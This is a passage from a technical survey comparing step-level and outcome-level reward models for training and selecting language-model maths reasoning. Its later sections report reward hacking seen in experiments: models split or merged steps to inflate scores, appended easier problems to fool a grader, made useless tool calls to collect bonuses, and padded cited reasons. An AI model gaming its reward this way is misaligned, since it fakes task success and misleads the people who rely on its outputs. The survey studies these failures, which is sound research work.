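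Faulty reasoning also made it harder to tell which answers to trust. When the process-trained model could decline the 30 per cent of problems where its grader, the PRM, was least confident, its rate of wrong answers fell about fivefold, from 14.1 to 2.7 per cent. The outcome-trained model's rate fell only threefold.

The last two rows of the table compare the graders directly, and the PRM was only slightly better. This is weak evidence about step labels, because Uesato and colleagues had labels for only 1,560 solutions and started the PRM from the ORM's parameters. The ORM had also learned to judge steps. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85 per cent of the time, but only 77 per cent of the time with the final-answer labels it had trained on. The result was similar for final steps alone, so the difference does not seem to come from correct early steps in solutions that later went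 wrong.

Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for an ORM than working out the answer. Most wrong steps in maths lead to wrong answers, so an ORM could learn to give "3 × 8 = 26" a low score even though that step is labelled 1 in the pencil example. They warn that this may not happen in subjects where bad steps often lead to good results.

### Eight hundred thousand step labels

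In 2023, Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with harder problems and far more step labels. They used MATH, a set of competition problems, and built their graders from GPT-4. People marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were valid but misleading or unhelpful. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Most of these solutions had a wrong final answer but a high score from the latest process reward model (PRM), so the model had missed a mistake.

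For each of 500 test problems, each grader chose one of 1,860 solutions. The PRM's choice was correct for 78.2 per cent of problems, the ORM's for 72.4 per cent, and the most common answer for 69.6 per cent. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On 234 questions from recent exams, with 100 solutions each, the PRM scored 72.9 per cent, the ORM 63.8 and the most common answer 61.3.

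These results don't isolate the effect of step labels. The ORM trained on about ten times as many solutions, while the PRM's training solutions were chosen to be especially informative. Final-answer labels also count solutions like the one about Maya's pencils as correct. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which every grader trained on the same solutions. Human labels for all of them would have cost too much, so the large PRM supplied the labels in two of three versions:

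| Version | What the grader learned from | Label for the pencil solution |
|---|---|---|
| Process | The large PRM's judgement of each step, up to the first mistake | First step wrong |
| Outcome, from the large PRM | Whether the large PRM accepted every step | Wrong |
| Outcome, from the answer | Whether the final answer was right | Correct |

The process version did best at every amount of training data, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. The outcome version with labels from the large PRM came second, clearly ahead of the one with labels from final answers.

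The two outcome versions differ in how they treat right answers with wrong reasoning. Lightman and colleagues consider the large PRM's outcome labels the more relevant baseline because they think such solutions are more common in MATH than in other subjects, though they leave the judgment to readers. Their baseline is good for measuring the value of knowing where a mistake is, since the same judge supplies the step labels and the outcome labels, and the outcome labels omit only the location. But anyone with a judge that can assess every step already has step labels. Someone deciding whether to pay for step labels would usually have only final answers as the alternative, and step labels have a larger advantage over that baseline.

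Knowing where a mistake occurs is especially useful on hard problems. If 95 per cent of a model's solutions to a problem are wrong, learning that another one is wrong provides only 0.07 bits of information. Learning which of ten equally likely steps contains the first mistake provides 3.3 bits.

Uesato and colleagues trained their 2022 PRM on few step labels, which may also explain why they found so little difference between their graders. In Lightman and colleagues' smaller experiment, a grader with a few step labels did about as well as one with many outcome labels. Lightman and colleagues also found that labelling convincing wrong solutions instead of randomly chosen ones made step labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

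### Step labels without people

Researchers can label steps automatically if they know the right final answer. *Math-Shepherd* does this by having a language model complete the solution several times from each step. The *soft label* for the step is the share of these completions that reach the right answer:

$$c_t = \frac{\text{completions from step } t \text{ that reach the right answer}}{\text{all completions from step } t}$$

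The *hard label* is 1 if at least one completion reaches the right answer and 0 if none does. With eight completions per step, the labels might look like this:

| Step | Valid? | Right answers | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 8 = 24 | Yes | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 × 8 = 26 | No | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 |
| An unusual but sound first step on an olympiad problem | Yes | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

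In two completions in the second row, the model noticed the mistake or made another that cancelled it. In the third row, the step was fine but the model couldn't solve the rest of the problem. The labels therefore measure the model's chance of success from that point, and the same step could get a different label if a stronger model completed the solution.

More completions don't solve this problem. Suppose completions from an invalid step reach the right answer 5 per cent of the time. The chance that the step wrongly gets a positive hard label is 19 per cent with four completions, 34 per cent with eight and 96 per cent with 64. A valid step with the same 5 per cent chance of success would get a positive label just as often, so no number of completions can distinguish the two steps.

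Math-Shepherd reports that hard labels based on four completions were right for 86 per cent of 160 GSM8K steps checked by hand. Accuracy fell with more completions, probably because more invalid steps were labelled correct. The labels were still useful. Choosing from 256 solutions by a 70-billion-parameter model, the PRM reached 44.5 per cent on MATH problems and an ORM reached 40.4. On the easier GSM8K, they reached 93.2 and 91.8.

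The automatic labels also beat PRM800K's human labels there, but this doesn't show that automatic labels are better. There were four times as many automatic labels, and they came from solutions much more like the ones in the test, whereas the solutions in PRM800K were written by GPT-4.

#### Searching for the first mistake

Labelling every step this way takes many completions. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number by using binary search to find the first mistake. The method samples completions from the middle of a wrong solution. If any of them reaches the right answer, it treats the first half as sound and searches the second half; otherwise it searches the first. With 16 steps and eight completions at each point checked, this takes about 32 completions instead of 128.

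The search also reuses completions. With the same compute, it produced 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from labelling every step. Luo and colleagues trained their PRM on 1.5 million of them and used its scores to weight a vote among 64 solutions. This raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini Pro on 500 MATH problems from about 51 per cent to 69.4 per cent. An unweighted vote reached 67.2 per cent, so the PRM contributed only about 2 of the 18 points. A PRM trained on PRM800K reached 67.6 per cent in the same test.

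A PRM trained on soft labels classified 70.1 per cent of steps correctly, compared with 63.3 per cent for one trained on hard labels. This makes sense because a soft label preserves the difference between two successes out of eight and eight out of eight.

### Valid steps and promising steps

An ORM can estimate the chance of success without any extra completions. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, prove this for graders that learn to predict the final result from every partial solution. Suppose that ten training solutions begin with the same steps, and seven of them reach the right answer. If the grader gives this shared beginning a score of $v$, the squared error is

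$$7(1 - v)^2 + 3v^2$$

This is lowest at $v = 0.7$, the share of these solutions that succeeded. With enough data, the grader's score for any partial solution is therefore the probability of reaching the right answer from there. Reinforcement learning researchers call this probability a *value*.

An ORM and a PRM trained on soft labels have the same target when the same model writes both the solutions and the completions. Most partial solutions occur only once in the training data, so the ORM has to generalise from similar ones. The PRM gets a more precise label for each step, but this takes more compute. A PRM trained on human judgements of validity has a different target. "Process reward model" covers both kinds, so results are hard to compare without checking where the labels came from.

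The better target depends on the task. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Starting from 1, 1, 4 and 6, the step 6 − 4 = 2 is valid but leaves 1, 1 and 2, which can't make 24. Yu and colleagues found that labels for validity matched labels for steps that were both valid and helpful only 56.9 per cent of the time in this game, compared with 98.6 per cent in GSM8K.

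They also used the graders to choose steps while the model was still writing. In the Game of 24, a PRM trained on validity failed to guide the model towards right answers, but the outcome-trained grader guided it well. With that grader and 20 candidates, the model solved 78.7 per cent of the games, up from 11 per cent without a grader. In GSM8K, 65.8 per cent of solutions were correct with the outcome-trained grader and 65.9 per cent with the PRM. A third grader, trained to reward steps that were both valid and helpful, reached 67.4 per cent.

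Labeling steps for both validity and helpfulness also sped up learning in the Game of 24, but the outcome-trained grader eventually caught up. So the chance of success is a sensible target for choosing the next step, and step labels mainly help the grader learn faster from limited data. But if a student or a mathematician is going to rely on the argument in a finished solution, the grader needs to check that each step is valid, because an invalid step can still lead to the right answer.

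### Finding mistakes in harder proofs

Researchers can also test how well graders judge the steps, instead of how often they pick a right answer. In ProcessBench, a benchmark from 2024, a grader must find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there is none. The grader's score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on faulty ones. A grader that accepts 95 per cent of the correct solutions but finds the mistake in only 10 per cent of the faulty ones scores 18. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026), which studies graders on this task, has a separate category for graders that reject a faulty solution but blame the wrong step.

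Most ProcessBench problems have a short final answer. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a harder test, *Hard2Verify*, from 80 recent olympiad-level problems whose solutions are mostly proofs or other open-ended arguments. Three leading models of the time wrote 200 solutions, and experts spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps. They marked a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, relied on an earlier mistake or lacked sufficient justification.

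Scores were much lower on Hard2Verify than on ProcessBench. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a leading PRM, fell from 78.3 to 37.3, and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, a general language model used as a grader, fell from 58.0 to 2.5. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest Hard2Verify score, 69.7. The weaker graders accepted nearly every step, including claims with too little support. In one case, a grader accepted a general claim that the solution had proved for only one value.

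Harder problems and solutions from stronger models probably both contributed to the drop. Pandit and colleagues also note that labels based on completions show whether a step could lead to a correct answer, not whether the step is correct. Proofs often have no short answer to check, and in those cases these labels aren't available. Step judgements are most useful for proofs, because a proof is valid only if every step is. One of the written solutions was meant to argue by cases but considered only one. The experts marked that step as incomplete, while a grader accepted it.

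Some of the better graders scored higher when asked to judge every step instead of only locating the first mistake. GPT-5 rose from 69.7 to 75.7 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 52.5 to 62.8, but several weaker graders got worse. Writing more before the verdict also helped, raising the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B from 61.5 to 74.6 on judging individual steps. For its smaller version, a majority vote among up to 16 quick judgements was hardly better than a single one.

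#### Graders that write out their checks

Older PRMs output only a score for each step. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal, Logeswaran and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM to explain its judgement of each step before scoring it. Trained on only 1 per cent of the labels in PRM800K, it beat older PRMs on several maths tests. It also beat PRMs trained on all the labels by 8 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions and by 4.5 per cent on programming problems. A model that can already reason well seems to need far fewer step labels to become a good grader.

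*ScalePRM* (2025) tries to avoid relying on known answers, which Math-Shepherd and Luo and colleagues both need. After a solution is checked, a language model critiques the check, looking for missed errors and correct steps that were wrongly rejected. The training labels therefore depend on how well models can check each other's work.

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) tested how well models judged their own solutions after reinforcement learning had made them better at particular subjects. The models generally became better at judging whether their final answers were right, but they could become worse at judging the steps. A model trained to use tools over many turns was the best judge of steps, perhaps because that training required it to keep checking its own progress.

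### Outside mathematics

The evidence for step labels is weaker in other subjects. Lightman and colleagues also tested their models on recent chemistry and physics exams. The PRM scored 80.0 per cent in chemistry, compared with 68.9 for the ORM, and 86.7 per cent in physics, compared with 77.8. This suggests that a PRM trained on maths can transfer to nearby subjects, but the exams had only 60 chemistry questions and 45 physics questions, and many such questions involve calculation.

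A broader comparison found no general advantage for step labels. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained ORMs and PRMs on the same questions from 14 subjects, including law and medicine. They tested graders that output only a score and graders that write out a check first. In maths, score-only PRMs beat score-only ORMs, which confirmed the earlier result. Across the 14 subjects, score-only PRMs and ORMs did about equally well. Among graders that wrote out a check, the ORM did best overall and the PRM was not competitive.

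Lee and colleagues attribute this partly to the length of the solutions. If a PRM has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting each valid step, independently of the others, it accepts 82 per cent of correct 10-step solutions but only 36 per cent of correct 50-step ones. Long solutions also more often contain a mistake that the model later corrects. A PRM that stops at the first mistake gives these solutions a low score even though the final answer is right. This is a flaw when the PRM is used to choose answers, but a teacher looking for an example solution might want mistakes to be penalised this way.

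The quality of the labels may matter more. Lee and colleagues used human labels from PRM800K for maths, but a language model labelled the steps for the other subjects. When they deliberately added errors to the maths labels, the score-only PRM performed much worse, while the ORM that wrote out its checks still performed well. The PRM that wrote out its checks was also robust in that test, so label errors alone can't explain its poor results elsewhere.

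They trace those results to how they selected the training data. They had a language model write sample checks and kept only those whose verdicts matched the labels. The ORM's checks needed only one matching verdict, while the PRM's had to match on every verdict up to the first mistake, which is less likely for a long solution. This left 94,156 examples for the PRM and 171,780 for the ORM, and the PRM's examples were too short on average to prepare it for long solutions. In maths, where the labels were cleaner, the two sets were almost the same size.

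The comparison therefore shows that cheap step labels can be worse than reliable outcome labels. It doesn't show how well a PRM would do with expert step labels in law or medicine, which would cost far more. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) consider it an open question whether process supervision in maths teaches models to find errors in subjects where reasoning is less orderly. *FindTheFlaws* provides expert-checked solutions with marked errors in medicine, science, coding, maths and the constructed language Lojban, which researchers can use to test this. On some of these tasks, the experts found errors better than the best models tested.

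## Step rewards in reinforcement learning

A grader that picks the best of several solutions leaves the language model that wrote them unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the grader's scores change the model, because training makes highly scored text more likely. The model can then learn to write whatever the grader scores highly, so flaws in the grader matter much more.

Checking the final answer with a program avoids most of these flaws but brings back the credit assignment problem. Suppose a model writes a 40-step solution whose only mistake is at step 31. The reward is 0, wherever the mistake is, and training makes all 40 steps less likely, including the 30 sound ones before the mistake. Over many attempts, training still tends to favor sound steps, because they appear more often in successful solutions. Good step rewards could achieve the same with fewer attempts.

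### The same algorithm with either reward

*Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO) is a common algorithm for training reasoning models. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it for the models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model writes a group of $G$ solutions to the same question, 16 in DeepSeek's case. A program gives each solution a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm compares it with the rest of the group:

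$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If two of four solutions are right, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right solutions have an advantage $A_i$ of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to increase

$$\frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \left[ \min\left( \rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1 - \varepsilon, 1 + \varepsilon)\, A_i \right) - \beta D_{KL} \right]$$

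Here $\rho_i$ is the solution's probability under the new parameters divided by its probability under the parameters that produced it. Training raises this ratio for solutions with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. Clipping removes any benefit from changing a probability by more than a set fraction at once, and the KL term keeps the model close to a reference version.

Every token in a solution has the same advantage, so when two wrong steps lead to a right answer, as in the example about Maya's pencils, training reinforces both steps.

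To use step rewards, the algorithm needs a separate advantage for each step. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, give step $j$ of solution $i$ credit for its own score and the scores of all later steps:

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar{c}}{\sigma(c)}$$

$S_i$ is the number of steps in the solution, and the mean $\bar{c}$ and standard deviation $\sigma(c)$ cover all steps in the group. Suppose two solutions both end in a wrong answer, but a process reward model (PRM) finds two valid steps in one and only one in the other:

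| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A: scores | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Solution A: credit | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Solution A: advantage | 1.79 | 0.45 | −0.89 |
| Solution B: scores | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Solution B: credit | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Solution B: advantage | 0.45 | −0.89 | −0.89 |

An outcome reward would give both solutions 0, so the model would learn nothing from the group. With step rewards, training reinforces the valid steps and discourages the invalid ones. But a step's credit also depends on its position. Three valid steps in a row have credits of 3, 2 and 1, so the last can get a negative advantage even though it is as valid as the first.

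### How much can step rewards save?

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Zeyu Jia, Alexander Rakhlin and Tengyang Xie examine how much a learner loses if it sees only the total reward of each trajectory. They assume this total is the sum of hidden step rewards. The learner finds the step rewards whose sums best fit the recorded totals, then passes them to any algorithm that needs step rewards. For example, if a trajectory with steps A and C has a total of 1, and another with steps A and D has a total of 0, then C must be worth 1 more than D, although nobody graded either step.

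Their main theorem limits the error of this method. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\left| J_{\hat{r}}(\pi) - J(\pi) \right| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}(\pi, \pi_{\text{off}})\, \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{|\mathcal{D}_O|}}$$

The sign $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor. The other terms are:

- $J(\pi)$ is the policy's true expected total reward, and $J_{\hat{r}}(\pi)$ is the estimate from the fitted step rewards.
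- $H$, the *horizon*, is the number of steps in a trajectory.
- $|\mathcal{D}_O|$ is the number of recorded trajectories.
- $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions the learner can choose from, which must include the true one.
- $C_{\text{sa}}$ measures how well the data cover what $\pi$ does. For each state and action, it compares how often $\pi$ reaches that pair with how often $\pi_{\text{off}}$, the policy that produced the data, reaches it. $C_{\text{sa}}$ is the largest of these ratios.

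Surprisingly, $C_{\text{sa}}$ is enough. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options each, and earlier choices don't affect later states. The data come from random choices, while $\pi$ always picks the same option. Each action $\pi$ takes is twice as likely under $\pi$ as in the data, so $C_{\text{sa}} = 2$. But its whole sequence of 20 actions is about a million times as likely under $\pi$ as in the data. If learning from outcomes depended on the ratio for whole sequences, as many researchers assumed, it would be exponentially harder than learning from steps.

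Jia, Rakhlin and Xie conclude that outcome feedback is no harder than step feedback, up to polynomial factors in the horizon $H$. This rules out an exponential gap, but a polynomial one can still be large. To keep the bound constant, the number of trajectories has to grow with $H^3$, so doubling the number of steps multiplies it by eight. A ten-step task could need 1,000 times as many trajectories with outcome feedback and still be consistent with the theorem. The true gap may be much smaller, and they leave removing these factors to future research.

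The theorem is also hard to apply to language models. It covers a fixed set of recorded trajectories, whereas GRPO keeps generating new ones. A language model writes token by token, so its state is all the text so far, and two different beginnings never lead to the same state. $C_{\text{sa}}$ then becomes about as large as the ratio for whole trajectories, as Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge for a related training method. The reward from checking the final answer also isn't always a sum of correct step rewards, since the solution about Maya's pencils has no valid step but gets a reward of 1.

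#### Which step rewards are safe?

Math-Shepherd computes soft labels by completing a solution many times from a given step. These labels estimate the step's *Q-value*, the expected return from taking an action and then following a given policy. A step's advantage is its Q-value minus the expected return just before the step.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that the exact advantages of any policy are sound step rewards, while Q-values can make a worse policy look best. To illustrate the difference, suppose a maths problem allows an elegant first step or a routine one, and the model picks each half the time. After the elegant step, the model finds the right continuation 30 per cent of the time, and that continuation always leads to the right answer. After the routine step, it gets the right answer 80 per cent of the time. Its overall chance of success is therefore 55 per cent.

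| Route | Q-values | Sum | Advantages | Sum | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elegant step, right continuation | 0.3, 1.0 | 1.3 | −0.25, 0.70 | 0.45 | 1.0 |
| Routine step, routine continuation | 0.8, 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.25, 0 | 0.25 | 0.8 |

The Q-values favour the routine route because they count its good prospects twice. The advantages favour the better route because they add up to the route's chance of success minus 0.55. The other terms cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie construct a case where training on Q-values loses at least a third of the maximum possible reward.

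#### The case for a large saving

A doctoral thesis by Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion. It derives a ratio between the number of examples a learner needs with outcome labels and with step labels:

$$\frac{T_{\text{out}}}{T_{\text{proc}}} = \Theta\left(\frac{n}{\ln n}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps, and $\Theta$ means that the ratio grows at this rate, apart from constant factors. Ignoring those factors, the ratio is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100.

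In the argument, each of $n$ models has one weak step, in a different place for each model, and does slightly better on its other steps, so all of them get the right answer equally often. Final answers therefore give little information about which step is weak, while step labels show it directly. Step labels have this advantage only if models can have the same distribution of answers but reason differently, a condition Guo calls *chain non-redundancy*.

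The two results are compatible because they concern different tasks. Guo's learner has to learn a grader that judges whether a chain of reasoning is correct. The learner in the theorem by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie needs a policy that earns a high total reward, and it can find one even if it assigns some credit to the wrong steps. The sizes don't conflict either, because a factor of $n / \ln n$ is smaller than $n$ and so falls within "polynomial factors".

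The two error bounds in Guo's theorem differ only by a logarithmic factor, so they don't establish the exact formula for the ratio by themselves. Guo measured a ratio of 4.8 on MATH problems, where solutions averaged 14.3 steps. The formula gives 5.4, or 4.1 after a correction for wrong step labels. This is good evidence that step labels can reduce the number of examples needed to train a grader several-fold, but a single average length can't show how the saving grows with $n$. Guo says that the same saving carries over to reinforcement learning with step rewards, but the theorem is about graders and doesn't establish this.

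### Splitting steps and merging them

These theorems assume that the step rewards are accurate or that their errors are small. In training, the model can also change what counts as a step. In *ScalePRM*, Salman Rahman and colleagues used GRPO to train a maths model with seven billion parameters, with rewards from a PRM that explains its judgement of each step before giving a verdict on the whole solution. One of their rewards combined the share of correct steps with the verdict:

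$$r = 0.4 \cdot \frac{k}{n} + 0.6 \cdot y$$

Here $k$ of the $n$ steps are correct, and $y$ is 1 if the PRM accepts the solution and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a rejected solution has one correct step and one wrong step. Its reward is 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.20. If the model splits the correct step into nine trivial ones, the reward rises to 0.4 × 9/10 = 0.36, though the answer is still wrong.

GRPO magnifies this difference. If half the group has a reward of 0.20 and the other half 0.36, the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if half the solutions were right and half were wrong.

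The model learned to split its steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps after 80 rounds of training, and after 270 rounds it used 39, with simple additions spread over several steps. This reward gave the lowest test accuracy of the four that Rahman and colleagues tried.

Another design, which they took from earlier research, had the opposite effect. Each correct step earns $1/K$ and each wrong one $-1/K$, where $K$ is the number of steps in the solution. The algorithm then normalises these rewards across all steps from all solutions and gives each step the sum of its own reward and the later ones. Suppose one solution has four correct steps and another puts the same work into a single step. The five step rewards have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3:

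| Solution | Reward per step | After normalising | Credit for the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four correct steps | 0.25 | −0.5 | −2 |
| The same work as one step | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Both solutions are entirely correct, yet the algorithm discourages the one that shows its steps. Models trained this way began to put the whole solution into one step. The PRM still divided the text into parts, but it usually marked the first part as correct, which was enough to give the solution a positive advantage.

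Penalizing the number of steps can counter both tricks, but the designer must then decide how many steps a solution should have, and a hard problem may need many.

### Gaming learned graders and tool rewards

Some reward hacking does not involve steps. When Rahman and colleagues used only the grader's verdict as the reward and set no strict format rules, models attempted the given problem and then added a different one that they could solve. The grader judged the added problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero. A grader trained to output only a verdict failed in the same way, but later in training.

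DeepSeek's researchers had a similar concern when they decided against learned reward models for reasoning tasks. They had found that such models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and that retraining them takes a lot of compute and complicates the process. They instead used simple rules that compared the final answer with the known one or ran code against test cases, and also checked the format. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training.

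*DeepSeek-R1* is often cited as evidence against process supervision, but its objection about reward hacking applies equally to learned models that grade outcomes. The researchers used learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, which a simple rule can't check. They limited these models to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

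A step reward can also go wrong when a program computes it. In *VTOOL-R1*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about charts and tables. The models could call a tool to highlight or hide part of the image before answering. When the researchers penalised failed tool calls, the models stopped using tools. The penalty encourages this if calls often fail. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1, half of the calls fail with a penalty of 0.5 each, and access to the tool raises the chance of a right answer by 10 percentage points. Each call then loses 0.25 on average in penalties and gains only 0.1 from better answers.

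Next, they gave a bonus for successful tool calls that led to a right answer. The models learned to make calls that passed the check for success without helping the reasoning, even when the researchers made the check stricter. Rewarding only the final answer worked better. Trained this way, a model with three billion parameters scored 64.0 per cent on chart questions, up from 51.8 per cent without tools before training. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, did not improve. It had already scored 88.0 per cent without tools, and it scored 86.7 per cent after training.

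### When the final answer teaches too little

Outcome rewards have their own problems, the simplest of which is that GRPO learns only from differences within a group. If each solution is right with probability $p$, all $G$ solutions get the same reward with probability

$$p^G + (1 - p)^G$$

For a hard problem with $p = 0.05$ and 16 solutions, the chance that they all fail is 44 per cent. When that happens, only the KL term still affects the model, pulling it back towards the reference version. Agrawal and colleagues measured how often every solution failed for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On MATH this happened for 45.6 per cent of problems before training and 39.9 per cent after one pass through the data. On DAPO-MATH, a harder set, the figures were 82.9 and 78.2 per cent.

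Outcome rewards also leave the reasoning unconstrained. The reasoning of DeepSeek's first model mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. An extra reward for sticking to one language made the text more readable but slightly lowered performance.

#### An exact check of the reasons

The harm a flawed reward does to reasoning is usually hard to judge, because nobody can measure the reasoning exactly. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can do so. A list of rules decides whether to allow or block an AI agent's action, based on ten features such as the tool, the user's role and earlier violations. The features have only 124,416 combinations, so the program can work out exactly which ones a decision depends on. The model explains a decision by citing features, and the exact reward is high if it cites those that matter and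 no others.

Suppose three features determine a decision. An explanation that cites only those three has an F1 score of 1. One that cites eight, including the three, has a recall of 1 but a precision of 3/8, so its F1 score is 0.55.

The researchers built seven flawed versions of this check. One scored only the decision, another tested whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision, and a third measured recall alone. Of the other four, one made random errors in reading the citations, one treated related features as the same, one used an outdated list of rules, and one used a language model as judge. Before any training, the researchers measured each version's *selection error*, the chance that it scores the worse of two explanations higher. They then trained a four-billion-parameter model on the different checks. The model's true score at the start was 0.731.

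| Check used in training | Selection error | The check's own score at the end | True score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Decision only | 0.504 | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Recall only | 0.132 | 0.974 | 0.692 |

The exact check clearly worked best. The decision-only check didn't distinguish good reasons from bad ones. It also gave the model nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 training steps, because the model already made the right decision nearly every time. The sufficiency and recall checks rewarded padding, since citing more features never lowers either score. By the end of training, the model sometimes cited eight features when only three mattered.

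Both of these checks evaluate the model's reasons, yet they left the model with worse reasons than the check that ignored them. So a flawed process reward can do more harm than an outcome reward, even if its selection error is lower, because it keeps pushing the model in the wrong direction. Other flaws did little damage: a check that couldn't distinguish three related features still led to a true score of 0.844, and the language-model judge did about as well as the exact check.

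Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the sufficiency experiment under ten other conditions. The true score was lower than with the exact check in all ten, and by more than two standard errors in seven, but the size of the loss varied widely. The experiments used small models and one narrow kind of task, and few practical tasks have an exact process check.

#### Direct comparisons

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a model with only half a billion parameters on GSM8K. Their step reward was the share of steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. They also tried three mixtures with the outcome reward:

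| Weight of step reward | Weight of outcome reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 53.8 |

The step reward did best by 10 points, but it also used more information, because the reference solutions showed the model how to reach each answer. The low result for the mixture with a weight of 0.1 may mean that the two signals conflict, as Palandye and colleagues suggest, or it may be ordinary variation between training runs.

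In the paper's results, the step reward led to less valid reasoning, although the abstract says it led to more. On 45 test questions, 22 per cent of the solutions from the model trained on step rewards were logically valid, compared with 40 per cent for outcome rewards and 60 per cent for the mixture with a weight of 0.9. The step-trained model also wrote the longest solutions, averaging 6.5 steps more than the reference, and often contradicted itself. These percentages are rough because there were so few questions, but they suggest that a model can learn to produce many matching calculations without connecting them properly.

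Rahman and colleagues trained models using either their best PRM's verdict or a check against the true answers as the reward. Models trained on the verdict averaged 47.4 per cent across six maths tests, and those trained on the true answers averaged 43.9. The gap was about the same when the researchers averaged 16 attempts at each problem. The PRM may have done better because a grader that checks the steps can reject a right answer reached by luck. The PRM's explanations also seem to matter. On the three tests where the researchers compared all the graders, models trained with a PRM that judged the steps without explaining its judgements did worse than those trained on the true answers.

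### Letting the answer decide when steps count

Rahman and colleagues got their best result by combining the verdict with the step judgements. A solution's positive advantage goes only to the steps judged correct, and a negative advantage only to the steps judged wrong. In the 40-step example, with an accurate grader, this method would penalise step 31 but not the 30 sound steps before it.

This raised average accuracy on three tests from 41.1 per cent with the verdict alone to 44.0 per cent. Two of the tests have only 30 questions each, so one more right answer on either would add 1.1 points to the average, and the gain could easily be partly luck. The verdict also came from the PRM rather than from a comparison with the true answer, so both signals could share the same mistakes. Without a penalty on the number of steps, this design led to step splitting as well. The solutions became so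 long that the PRM missed most of the errors in them.

*VeriGate* relies on ground-truth answers wherever they are informative. If some solutions in a group are right and others are wrong, training uses ordinary GRPO with the outcome reward. If all are wrong, it uses step credit from a process reward model (PRM) instead. If all are right, the PRM stays off, since the model can already solve the problem.

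Agrawal and colleagues report average improvements of about 20 per cent for the model with 1.5 billion parameters and 12 per cent for one with seven billion. These figures average the relative gains on six tests, so tests with low starting scores count heavily. Average accuracy rose from 24.8 to 27.8 per cent for the smaller model and from 42.0 to 43.6 per cent for the larger one. About two thirds of the smaller model's gain came from a single competition test.

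Their comparisons for the smaller model show where the gain comes from:

| Training reward | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward, standard GRPO | 24.8 |
| Outcome reward, improved version of GRPO | 26.6 |
| Product of all step scores | 10.0 |
| Product of all step scores, only when every answer is wrong | 26.7 |
| Step credit on every problem | 21.7 |
| Step credit, only when every answer is wrong (VeriGate) | 27.8 |

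Using the PRM only for groups without a right answer made by far the largest difference. With this restriction, even the crude product of step scores did nearly as well as VeriGate's more careful method of assigning credit. A version that credited each step only with its own score, as myopic optimisation does, averaged 25.3 per cent. The lead over the best outcome-only method was just 1.2 points.

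Training on the product of step scores led to clear reward hacking. The PRM used in training gave the solutions an average score of 0.51, while a different PRM gave them 0.03. VeriGate's solutions scored 0.20 and 0.14 respectively. They may have been better reasoned, but they were not correct more often, as under 2 per cent of the answers were right with either method.

Agrawal and colleagues also prove that their step advantages don't change if a stylistic habit raises all the credits in a group by the same amount. But each step's credit is the sum of the scores from that step onward. If a habit adds 0.1 to every step's score, the first step of a ten-step solution gains 1.0 and the last gains 0.1, so training could still favour longer solutions. Training also relies on the PRM for the hardest problems, where its scores were least reliable. On DAPO-MATH, many correct solutions had low scores,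 and the smaller model would at first have depended on the PRM for more than four problems in five.

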